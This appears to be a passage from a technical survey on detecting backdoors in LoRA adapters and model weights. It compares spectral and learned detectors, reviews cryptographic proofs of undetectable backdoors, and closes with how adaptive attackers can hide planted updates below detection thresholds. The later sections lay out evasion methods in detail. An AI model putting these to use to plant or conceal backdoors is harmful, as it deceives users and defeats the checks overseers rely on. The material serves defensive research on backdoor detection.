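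The standard deviation of the norm across the 196 matrices separated all 30 poisoned adapters from all four clean ones (AUC 1.000), and the average norm did almost as well (AUC 0.983). The measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, close to chance, and Lelle concluded that the backdoor does not appear as a dominant singular direction. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the average entropy of the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would expect.

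The poisoned adapters had slightly larger norms than the clean ones, by 1.9% to 2.9% in the feed-forward matrices and 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. The statistic with the perfect score ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups was about a third as wide as the range of the clean adapters.

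Four clean adapters are also too few to set a threshold. Lelle placed it at the highest clean value, but a fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a 20% chance of exceeding that value and causing a false alarm. This is because each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest value.

The result did not carry over well to other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. The training seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was 0.556, although the average norm separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. With groups this small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly in the expected direction one time in twenty by chance, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

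On the original model, the threshold failed when only the adapter rank changed. A threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8, including three poisoned ones, and all six at rank 32, including three clean ones. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and use a threshold for that rank, but needs clean adapters to set that threshold.

### What the training recipes could explain

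The two studies differ in almost every aspect of their design:

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | Eight datasets | One dataset of 546 prompts |
| Main difference between clean adapters | Task | Random seed |
| Backdoor's output | "HACKED" | A label that the task already uses |
| Matrices examined | Four attention matrices in one layer | All 196, in every layer |
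| Strong statistics | Concentration, entropy, kurtosis | Norms |
| Weak statistics | Top singular value, norm | Concentration |

Differences in training can explain the disagreement over size. Lelle added the poisoned examples to the same 546 prompts each time and trained every adapter for 200 steps at the same learning rate, so the clean adapters were nearly the same size and a rise of 1% to 3% in the poisoned ones was visible. In a collection trained on eight datasets, the task also affects how far the weights move, and this variation could easily hide such a small rise.

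The results on concentration may differ because the attackers chose different outputs. "HACKED" is a strange answer to a maths question, so the adapter probably had to learn a new output direction for it. The token lists support this, since the top direction pointed towards the payload when the poison was strong. In the other study, the clean task had already taught the adapter to produce "BENIGN", so the backdoor only had to connect another input to that label. That task also needs only a one-word answer, so even the clean updates may have been quite concentrated.

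The choice of matrices probably mattered too. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers reduced the attack's success from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the attention value matrices never reduced it below 47%. A detector that examined only attention matrices would have missed the part of this adapter that seemed to contribute most to the attack.

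A more worrying possibility is that the classifiers detect how an adapter was trained rather than whether it has a backdoor. If the poisoned adapters in a benchmark come from fewer datasets than the clean ones, or train for longer, a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the dataset or the training time. Altaf's fine-tuning runs, which contained no backdoors, showed that the type of data alone can more than double the share of energy in the strongest direction.

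Controls trained to give normal answers to the same triggered prompts, like those in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, could separate these explanations. If the concentration rose only in the backdoored adapters, the backdoor would be the likely cause. Neither study included such controls.

### Detectors on a shared collection

A larger collection of adapters lets researchers test detectors on attacks left out of training. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) released PADBench, a set of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that covers several base models, tasks, ranks and variants of LoRA. Their detector, also called PEFTGuard, stacks the full changes to the query and value matrices from all layers and feeds them to a small neural network, rather than reducing the adapter to a few statistics. For Llama 2 7B, this input contains more than a billion numbers.

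PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate when the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor. The results were much worse when Sun and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another. The four attacks below were on a news-classification task. Their triggers were a fixed sentence about a 3D film, a rare string such as "cf", a particular sentence structure, and text rewritten in a biblical style. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the AUC in brackets:

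| Attack in training | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare string | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% (0.996) | 54% (0.851) | 54% (0.892) | 64% (0.965) |
| Rare string | 50% (0.670) | 100% (1.000) | 50% (0.722) | 50% (0.662) |
| Sentence structure | 61% (0.845) | 57% (0.828) | 99% (0.998) | 95% (0.986) |
| Biblical style | 50% (0.718) | 50% (0.795) | 50% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

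An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, but the AUCs show that the classifier still tended to score backdoored adapters higher than clean ones. Accuracy was low because the threshold was in the wrong place, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell where to move it. Training on three attacks at once, with some additional techniques, raised the accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

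After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, PEFTGuard had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. It rated every clean adapter as more likely to be backdoored than every backdoored one. A version trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the two groups were easy to separate, but a pattern associated with backdoors in LoRA adapters was associated with clean adapters in AdaLoRA. This is hard to reconcile with a universal backdoor signature in the weights.

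Pitzalis and colleagues designed a detector to transfer better. It computes sixteen spectral statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. This gives about 49,000 numbers for a Llama 2 7B adapter, which go into a logistic regression. On familiar kinds of backdoor, the AUC was 0.9986. When they left one of the four news attacks out of training, the AUC on that attack was between 0.910 and 0.989, compared with 0.802 to 0.884 for PEFTGuard. However, they had limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours, and Sun and colleagues got about equally good results with their additional techniques.

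The new detector also did poorly on some adapters. Its AUC was 0.635 on a backdoor triggered by a single odd word when that attack was missing from its training data, and 0.263 on AdaLoRA, where it too mostly rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The accuracy that Pitzalis and colleagues report would be difficult to match in practice, because they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set.

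They also tested the earlier version of the method by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on PADBench. On attacks left out of training, its average AUC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. It also did poorly when trained and tested on the same attack, with an AUC of 0.45 for the rare string, 0.41 for the sentence structure and 0.64 for the biblical style. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the method, because PADBench has only query and value matrices and these adapters had rank 256 instead of 16. The later version, which keeps the four matrices separate, might do better, but the retest shows that five statistics from one layer are not a general marker of backdoors.

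Singular values also don't show what an adapter has learned, though singular vectors might. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses the top left singular vector to screen image adapters for child sexual abuse material. This vector encodes the subject of the training images and continues to do so after rescaling and added noise. It can also reveal a subject hidden behind a trigger. Users of such a test must know what harmful content they are looking for and have suitable stand-in examples to train it on.

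### What a perfect score means on a public hub

Fifty clean adapters are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector with a true false positive rate of 5.8% would still make no errors on 50 clean adapters about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Zero errors in 50 is therefore compatible with any rate up to 5.8% at the 95% confidence level.

Suppose that a hub has 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned. A rate of 5.8% on the other 9,990 gives about 580 false alarms. The next table shows how the upper limit falls as the number of clean test adapters grows, provided that the detector makes no errors:

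| Clean adapters tested | Highest compatible false positive rate | False alarms on the hub at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The second row roughly matches the combined results for the three model families, if one treats their separately calibrated detectors as a single method. The researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to show that false alarms would not outnumber real backdoors. The hub in this example is also small compared with Hugging Face, the largest public hub. Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 adapters there in January 2024, and Lelle puts the number at hundreds of thousands.

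A detector with 580 false alarms could still be useful as a first filter. It would cut the number of adapters to examine from 10,000 to about 590, which a slower test that runs the models could then check. This works only if the filter misses few backdoors, and catching 50 out of 50 is also consistent with a miss rate of up to 5.8%.

These limits don't apply to adapters on a hub, which come from a different population than the test set. The benign test adapters in the earlier version of the Llama benchmark came from four of the datasets used for calibration, and all had the same rank. On a hub, publishers choose their own ranks, learning rates, training lengths and target matrices, and train for tasks that the benchmark doesn't include. The false positive rate on a hub could therefore be well above 5.8%. A better test would use adapters from many independent publishers, but someone would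 first have to establish that they were clean.

The poisoned adapters are not representative either. Every one in the benchmark by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues produced "HACKED", but a real attacker might prefer a subtle flaw in code or a slightly biased product recommendation. Such outputs are closer to what the adapter already does, so learning them might add a weaker new direction to its weights. PADBench is more varied, but its poisoning rate is always 5%, and a lower rate could leave fainter traces.

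None of these test adapters was designed to evade a spectral test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that an attacker could spread the update over more directions or matrices, and Pitzalis and colleagues leave attackers who imitate clean spectra to future work. Sun and colleagues altered the weights of finished adapters to fool PEFTGuard, but did not train a backdoored adapter to look clean from the start.

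### Backdoors that survive later training

A clean adapter can also run on a poisoned base model. A detector that checks only the adapter would correctly pass it, but the combined model would still have a backdoor. Luong and Chen (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026) studied why training a clean adapter usually fails to remove the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite this work as support for their spectral signature, but the paper examines clean adapters on poisoned models, so it provides little evidence about what a poisoned adapter looks like.

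Luong and Chen analyse a single linear layer, with the adapter's change multiplied by a scaling factor s. The adapter overrides the backdoor on a triggered input if

s > (ρ_b/ρ_e) × (σ_base/σ_adapter)

Here σ_base and σ_adapter are the top singular values of the base matrix and of the adapter's change. The backdoor's strength, ρ_b, is its push towards the attacker's label as a share of the largest push that the base matrix could give. The adapter's net alignment, ρ_e, is its push towards the correct label on a clean input, minus the most that the trigger can change this push. (The paper defines ρ_b as a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, but the guarantee requires the actual strength or an upper bound.)

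If ρ_b is 0.5, ρ_e is 0.25 and the base matrix's top singular value is ten times the adapter's, s must exceed 20. Luong and Chen found that ordinary adapters rarely reached the threshold because they were much weaker than the base weights and poorly aligned with the clean task. Strengthening an adapter enough after training suppressed the backdoor, but a very large factor also made the model less accurate on clean inputs.

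In their experiments, the poisoned models first learned a backdoor with a success rate above 95%, then received further training on clean data. The table gives the success rates afterwards for a rare-token trigger and a task of judging the sentiment of film reviews:

| Model | Clean LoRA training | Clean full fine-tuning | Modified LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
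| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |

The modified method randomly drops some of the base weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task. It also penalises overlap with the base model's singular directions, and at the end it scales up the adapter until its top singular value matches the base model's. Full fine-tuning without these changes did not reliably remove backdoors. When the task was judging whether sentences are grammatical, the same kind of backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in all three models.

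Further training is no more reliable when the backdoor is in the adapter. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) continued training backdoored adapters on clean data, testing five attacks on each of three models. The average attack success rate went from 76.8% to 78.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 73.7% to 72.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.2% to 78.6% on Mistral 7B. However, the extra training was brief, taking less than a minute on Llama 3 8B.

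Huo and colleagues compare the adapted model with its trusted base using activations instead of singular values. At each layer, they subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gives a direction linked to refusal. In Llama 3.1, five backdoored adapters turned this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. But all five made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared, so the method might not detect a backdoor that inserts faulty code. Steering the model's activations back towards the base model's direction reduced the backdoors' average success rate to between 39% and 50%.

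A defender who can run the adapter could also monitor the values passed between its two thin matrices (16 values at rank 16). *LoRAScan* (2026) does this at 5% of the places where the adapter changes the model, and rejects inputs that produce a concentrated spike in these values. It rejected 98.49% of attacks on a standard benchmark. Like WeightWatch, it can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

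## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found in the weights

More clean adapters, better controls or a better choice of layers might fix many of the failures described so far. But cryptographers have proved that no such improvement would be enough for certain networks, because any efficient test that could tell a backdoored network from a clean one would also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. Each proof assumes that the problem is intractable and covers only a narrow class of networks.

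### Computational and statistical undetectability

Suppose a defender receives a network that is either clean or backdoored and must decide which. A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate. A test with a false positive rate of 5% and an advantage of 1% catches only 6% of backdoored networks.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, so a slower test might still find the backdoor. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if every test has an advantage close to zero, however long it runs. The largest advantage any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored distributions of weights.

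Whether a backdoor can be found also depends on what the defender can see. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to show that any classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient series of queries will reveal. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature-checking logic is easy to find in the weights. Spectral tests are used in the white-box setting, where the defender can read every weight and a backdoor is much harder to hide.

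### Looking for a sparse direction

A planted direction below the ordinary visibility threshold can be easier to detect if it is sparse. This problem is called sparse PCA detection, after principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance. The defender has n samples of d numbers each and must decide whether they are all Gaussian noise or have extra variance θ along an unknown direction with k non-zero entries. In a weight matrix, each row is a sample and each column corresponds to one of the layer's inputs, so a sparse direction involves only k inputs.

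Berthet and Rigollet (2012), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, analysed a test that exploits the sparsity of a direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a direction with 16 non-zero entries, the test amounts to keeping 16 columns, computing the top singular value of that narrow matrix, and repeating this for every choice of 16 columns. Sixteen columns contain far less noise than 4,096, so a weaker spike stands out. However, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁴ choices, far too many for any computer to check.

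A much faster test measures only the energy of each column. If the 16 entries are equal in size, a spike with θ = 0.72 raises the energy of 16 columns by about 4.5%. Chance variation in a column's energy has a standard deviation of about 2.2%, and the highest of 4,096 clean columns is typically about 8% above average. The highest of the 16 affected columns is then roughly level with the highest of the others, so the test is just beginning to detect the spike.

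| Test | Detects a spike above roughly | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | √(k ln d / n) | 0.18 |
| Known efficient methods | k√(ln d / n) | 0.72 |
| Ordinary top singular value | √(d/n) | 1 |

Between 0.18 and 0.72, an exhaustive search would find the spike, but no known efficient method can. An attacker who wants a computationally undetectable backdoor aims for this range.

The first two formulas leave out constant factors, so the boundaries of the gap are uncertain. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) also ignores the logarithm and gives k/√n as the limit for efficient methods. This limit is 0.25 in the example, which would make the gap much narrower. Berthet and Rigollet proved a guarantee for the exhaustive test with all the constants included, but for a matrix of this size and error rates of 5%, it requires θ to be about 1.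 The theory therefore establishes that a gap exists for sufficiently large matrices, but not how wide it is at 4,096 by 4,096.

The gap also depends on the number of non-zero entries. With 64 of them, the limit is about 0.36 for exhaustive search, while the k/√n formula gives 1 for efficient methods, the same as for ordinary singular values. Knowing that the direction is sparse then gives a defender who uses efficient methods little or no help.

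### The planted clique problem

The evidence that no efficient method can close the gap comes from a puzzle about graphs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a group of 4,096 know each other. A clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else. In a random network of N people, the largest clique rarely has more than about 2 log₂ N members, which is 24 here. Now suppose someone picks 40 people at random and introduces them all to one another. This planted clique is larger than any likely to arise by chance, so checking every group of 25 people would reveal that a clique had been planted, but it would take far too long.

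Under the planted clique conjecture, which is unproven, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than √N, which is 64 here. Brennan and Bresler list many kinds of algorithm that fail below √N, including spectral methods, and cite proofs that some broad families of algorithms must fail there.

A reduction turns the planted clique problem into sparse PCA by quickly converting a graph into a table of numbers. If the graph is purely random, the table looks like Gaussian noise, and if the graph has a planted clique, the table has a sparse spike. An efficient spike detector would therefore also detect planted cliques. Berthet and Rigollet made the first argument of this kind. Brennan and Bresler strengthened it so that the hardness result matches the best known efficient methods at every level of sparsity, apart from logarithmic factors and a slight change to the problem.

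They also found that sparse PCA could remain hard even if someone discovered a better algorithm for planted cliques. If cliques smaller than N^α are hard to detect for some α of at most ½, then the gap exists for directions with fewer than about n^(α/3) non-zero entries. This covers only very sparse directions, since even with α = ½ the limit is n^(1/6), which is 4 for n = 4,096. The direction in the example has 16 non-zero entries, the cube root of 4,096, and the hardness result for that level of sparsity needs the full conjecture.

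### Random networks with one hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first white-box results. Their networks have a single hidden layer with random Gaussian weights, and training fits only what comes after that layer. The attacker is a company that trains the model for a client. It runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

> Theorem. Suppose no polynomial-time algorithm can solve certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Take a network whose hidden units compute cosines of random Gaussian combinations of d inputs, with an output layer fitted by any method for linear classifiers. Then, for any data distribution and any ε > 0, whoever supplies the random weights can plant a backdoor whose key lets its holder flip an input's classification by changing about d^ε of its coordinates. No polynomial-time test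 with access to all the weights and training data can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one.

The assumption that lattice problems are hard is well studied, because much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on it. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the attacker shows the client the random numbers, because the client can't distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

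Singular values don't reveal this backdoor because they measure only variance, and the weights have almost normal variance in every direction. Along the secret direction, the weights' components cluster around evenly spaced values. Rounding numbers with a standard deviation of 1 to the nearest hundredth has a similar effect, but changes their variance by less than one part in 100,000.

A companion result covers ReLU hidden units, which replace negative values with zero. The secret direction is sparse and has slightly raised variance, and the proof relies on the planted clique conjecture. The number of non-zero entries in the direction must grow more slowly than √d, and the number of hidden units must grow in proportion to d. The backdoor can turn negative classifications into positive ones, but not the reverse.

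The published condition on the spike's strength, θ, is too loose because it allows θ to be any constant. By Brennan and Bresler's rates, θ has to stay below roughly k/√n, where n is the number of hidden units, for the spike to escape efficient tests. This limit shrinks towards zero as these networks grow, so an efficient test would eventually detect a spike of any fixed strength.

### What the key is worth

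A provably hidden backdoor may still not be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoors need much smaller changes to the input than ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model with no backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based construction lacks this advantage, because an efficient algorithm without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than those made with it. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

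The ReLU version seems to have a similar weakness. With Gaussian weights, the average output of the hidden units is proportional to the length of the input, and the classifier compares this average with a threshold. Suppose θ = 0.2 and normal inputs have length 1. Adding a vector of length 5 along the secret direction makes the average output about 5.6 times as large. Adding a vector of length 5.5 in a random direction does the same, so knowing the secret direction reduces the necessary change by only about a tenth. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimize this construction, which they included to show that their approach was general.

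The key is also easy to steal. An attacker activates either backdoor by adding a fixed vector to the input, so anyone who sees the same input with and without that vector can recover it by subtraction and use it on other inputs.

A client can avoid the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. The client can also average the model's output over many noisy copies of each input, which neutralizes small triggers without detecting the backdoor. Averaging fails if the trigger is larger than the client expected, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Ordinary training might also destroy the backdoor, since it keeps adjusting a network's hidden layers after their random start. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive this.

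### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to trained networks. The first difficulty was choosing what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from. The weights of a random network come from a known distribution, but a trained network is a single set of weights from a distribution that nobody can write down. The paper solves this by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights and using the noisy model as the clean reference.

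> Theorem. Suppose sparse PCA detection is hard for efficient algorithms. Take a trained classifier that ends in a fixed number of fully connected layers and classifies almost all inputs by a clear margin. Let the reference model be the same classifier with Gaussian noise, too small to overcome the margin, added to the incoming weights of some neurons in those layers. Let the backdoored model have the same kind of noise plus a sparse spike in each of those layers. If the spikes are weak enough, any polynomial-time test's advantage in telling the two models apart shrinks to zero as the layers get wider.

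The guarantee is weaker than those in cryptography, where an attacker's advantage normally has to shrink faster than any inverse power of the problem's size. Here it only has to shrink eventually, because the planted clique conjecture implies no more than that.

"Weak enough" means that θ must be well below k√(ln d / t), where t is the number of neurons with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues set k to about √d in their experiments, which makes this limit √(ln d) times the ordinary visibility threshold for those neurons, or 2.9 times the threshold when d = 4,096. Some spikes that satisfy the condition would therefore still produce an ordinary outlier once a defender subtracted the original weights.

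### Is the noisy model a fair reference?

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy model doesn't occur naturally. Training doesn't add Gaussian noise to the final weights, so the theorem compares the backdoored model with one a defender would rarely encounter.

Choudhary and colleagues defend the choice by proving that the noise leaves the classification unchanged wherever the margin is large enough, so the noisy model has no backdoor and a sound detector should pass it. Any efficient detector must flag the noisy model about as often as the backdoored one, and flags on the noisy model count as false alarms. In their experiments, the noisy model agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

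This is a good answer if the question is whether the model is harmful, but much less convincing if it is whether someone has tampered with it. A platform could reject both models and lose very little, since honest publishers have no obvious reason to add this noise. The theorem does not rule out an efficient test that flags every model with added noise and passes ordinary trained ones.

A defender who holds the original weights is in an even better position, because they can detect the backdoored model by comparing the files and can simply use the original. The proof covers such a defender only for the task of telling the two noisy models apart. Subtracting the original weights leaves noise in one case and noise plus a hidden spike in the other, and distinguishing these is exactly the sparse PCA problem.

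The difference would also look strange if the publisher presented the model as a fine-tuned version. It would be Gaussian noise in some neurons and exactly zero in the others, whereas all 13 official pairs that Altaf measured had much more structure than noise. An attacker could also fine-tune the model, but the theorem does not cover a reference that includes an honest update.

Eggen and colleagues also criticize the reliance on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions. The criticism applies to the proofs that the trigger signal reaches the output and that the noise is harmless. The reduction from sparse PCA concerns only the weights, so it doesn't depend on the type of unit.

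### How the theorem compares with the experiments

Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and image dataset. The trigger worked on 61% to 99.6% of images on average. Three published detectors, which all try to reconstruct the trigger and don't examine singular values, had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy ones. The best of the three, UNICORN, averaged 0.21 and reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations.

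Measuring accuracy on labelled images is a simpler test that would have done better on many of these models. The noisy models stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original accuracy. The backdoored models lost 5.9 to 9.1 points on average in the six convolutional settings, but only 0.2 to 1.4 points in the three vision transformers. This test is efficient, and according to the theorem no efficient test should have a noticeable advantage. At least the convolutional models therefore seem too small, or their spikes too strong, for the theorem to apply.

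Fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data removed some of the backdoors without detecting them first. The trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 3% in one network trained on house numbers, but stayed above 99% in two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

The sparse PCA backdoors leave a trace that an exhaustive search could find. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger, statistical result for a different kind of backdoor.

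> Theorem. Suppose that certain lattice problems are hard. Take a network whose inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, and whose first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n inputs to m outputs, with m much smaller than n. Suppose also that training leaves this layer unchanged, and that the later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. Then whoever supplies the first layer can hold a secret vector z that barely changes the output when added to any input, while no efficient algorithm can use the weights to find two inputs whose outputs are even roughly as close. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most √(m/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

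The owner's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the factor by which the later layers distort distances.

Suppose the first layer compresses 4,096 inputs to 64 outputs. Such a matrix maps a space of 4,032 dimensions to exactly zero, so inputs with no effect are normal. The vector z is unusual because all its entries are +1 or −1. There are 2^4096 such vectors, and an honest random matrix almost certainly maps some of them extremely close to zero. These vectors therefore exist for both the honest and backdoored networks, but only the backdoored network's owner knows one. The weights look normal because the attacker has added almost nothing to them.

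The backdoored matrix still has slightly low energy, because it has almost no component along z. If the entries have a variance of 1, an honest matrix of this size has an average energy of 262,144, with a standard deviation of 724. The backdoored matrix averages about 64 less. At a false positive rate of 5%, a test of the energy would catch about 6% of backdoored matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, up to constants, no test can beat this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

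### Collisions instead of chosen outputs

For a given input, this backdoor gives its owner a second, quite different input that the model treats as nearly identical. Such a collision could cause a false match in a system that compares faces or searches for copies of known images. The backdoor can't make the model produce an output that the attacker chooses, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of a sleeper agent.

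The requirement on the later layers also excludes most classifiers. A classifier with ten classes must compress its signal to ten numbers in its last layer, and the theorem allows compression only in the first. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore used a different kind of model for their demonstration, one that turns pictures of clothing into long lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values. For that shape, √(m/n) is 0.57 even before the missing factors are included, so the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor is hidden. They leave the actual distance at such sizes to future work.

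In separate tests on single matrices with 100 inputs, the secret vector produced collisions roughly a billion times closer than any that three simple search algorithms found. Backdoors this strong exceed the theorem's limit for matrices of that size. Some test could in principle detect them, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can.

They also propose a harmless use. Someone who trained a model could prove that they did by revealing a planted vector that nobody else could have found. The same vector can therefore serve as a backdoor or as proof of ownership, and nobody can tell from the weights which was intended.

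### Which attackers the proofs cover

In all three theorems, the attacker controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can hide.

A backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If the rule affects the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples from the same distribution could learn it by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

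Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a problem from cryptography.

This helps only a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, so it doesn't guarantee that a poisoned model's weights will look suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues do suspect that poisoning would leave detectable traces, because of the spectral method that Tran and colleagues developed for training data.

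Whether a defence is possible in principle also depends on how freely the attacker can choose the model's function. Kaneko cites work by Christiano and colleagues, who showed that some backdoors are indefensible when the attacker chooses the function directly. An attacker who poisons data cannot choose it directly, because the training process determines the function.

None of the three theorems applies to the language models and adapters in the detection experiments. Kalavasis and colleagues do have a white-box result for language models, based on a technique for scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that this technique is far too slow for practical use and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled programs. Draguns and colleagues built language-model backdoors that, according to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient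 attacker can trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. These backdoors are not fully hidden, so a defender might find the suspicious part of the network without being able to trigger it.

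## What attackers who know the test can do

An adaptive attacker can evade a search for outliers by keeping every planted direction below the visibility threshold, so most attackers will not need a cryptographic proof. Directions this weak may still be harmful.

### Harm below the threshold

In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, a planted term becomes visible at a strength of 64s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose an input of length one points exactly along the term's input direction. The noise turns it into an output of length 64s, but spreads that output over 4,096 directions, so only about s falls along the term's output direction. A term at the threshold adds 64s in that direction, and a term at a tenth of the threshold still adds 6.4s, several times as much as the noise.

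This push doesn't show up in the singular values because the noise alone stretches some other input even further. Most inputs hardly activate the planted term. A random input of length one has a component of about 1/64 along the term's input direction, so the term adds only about s to the output.

However, s measures only the diffuse part of the update, and the base model's weights also act on the trigger. If those weights are independent with a standard deviation of 100 times s, they typically contribute about 100s along the attacker's output direction. A push of 64s may then be too small to change the answer, unless the model's top answers already scored almost equally.

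Later layers can also dampen or amplify the push. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked out the smallest change to one weight matrix that produces a chosen output. Suppose an input reaches the layer as the vector z, and the layer's output has to move by the vector d. The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = dzᵀ/‖z‖²

This matrix has rank one, and its singular value is the length of d divided by the length of z. Changing the output for k inputs takes a matrix of rank at most k. The required d depends on the later layers, so a short d is enough if they amplify the right direction. In a five-layer network, changing the class of one data point required a change of norm at least 0.42 in the first layer, but only 0.10 in the fourth. A spectral test that uses the same cut-off for both layers therefore allows more harm in the fourth.

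Evans and Tanner also proved that a change to the weights cannot flip the prediction for a given input if the norm of the change is below γ/(√2L). Here γ is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, and L is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights. For one image, they measured γ = 2.55 and estimated L at about 564, which gives a limit of 0.0032. When they removed small weights from the network, the prediction flipped at a norm between 0.073 and 0.091, more than twenty times the limit. The limit is therefore too cautious to help a defender identify dangerous updates.

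### What evasion costs the attacker

Spreading a backdoor over more directions of one matrix weakens it, because the planted term cannot turn an input of length one into an output longer than its largest singular value, however many directions it has. Splitting the energy of a direction with strength 181s equally among sixteen directions hides the backdoor from an outlier test, but also reduces the longest possible output for such an input from 181s to 45s.

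An attacker can avoid this limit by changing more layers. If thirty layers each push by 64s in the same output direction, and nothing in between interferes, the total is 1,920s. Evans and Tanner found a similar advantage in a ten-layer linear network, where the total change needed to flip one label fell as they allowed more layers to change.

The defender can also exploit a shared output direction by joining the thirty weight differences side by side into a 4,096 by 122,880 matrix. In this matrix, the thirty planted terms combine into a single direction √30 times as strong as each term. The joined matrix contains more noise too, but an outlier now appears once each term exceeds about 27s instead of 64s. This cuts the largest push an attacker can hide from 1,920s to about 820s. The calculation assumes equal, independent noise in every layer, which real updates are unlikely to have.

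An attacker can also align the change with directions the model already uses, which produces no intruder dimensions. Ordinary inputs use those directions too, so the change may reduce accuracy. Subtracting the base model's weights also still exposes the change, because whatever the attacker added remains.

An attacker can even change a matrix a great deal while keeping all its singular values the same. Swapping the rows of the small base matrix from the first example, (8, 0) and (0, 6), exchanges its two outputs but leaves the singular values at 8 and 6. The difference between the two versions has a singular value of 14.1, larger than either of the original values, so this trick works only against a defender who lacks the base model.

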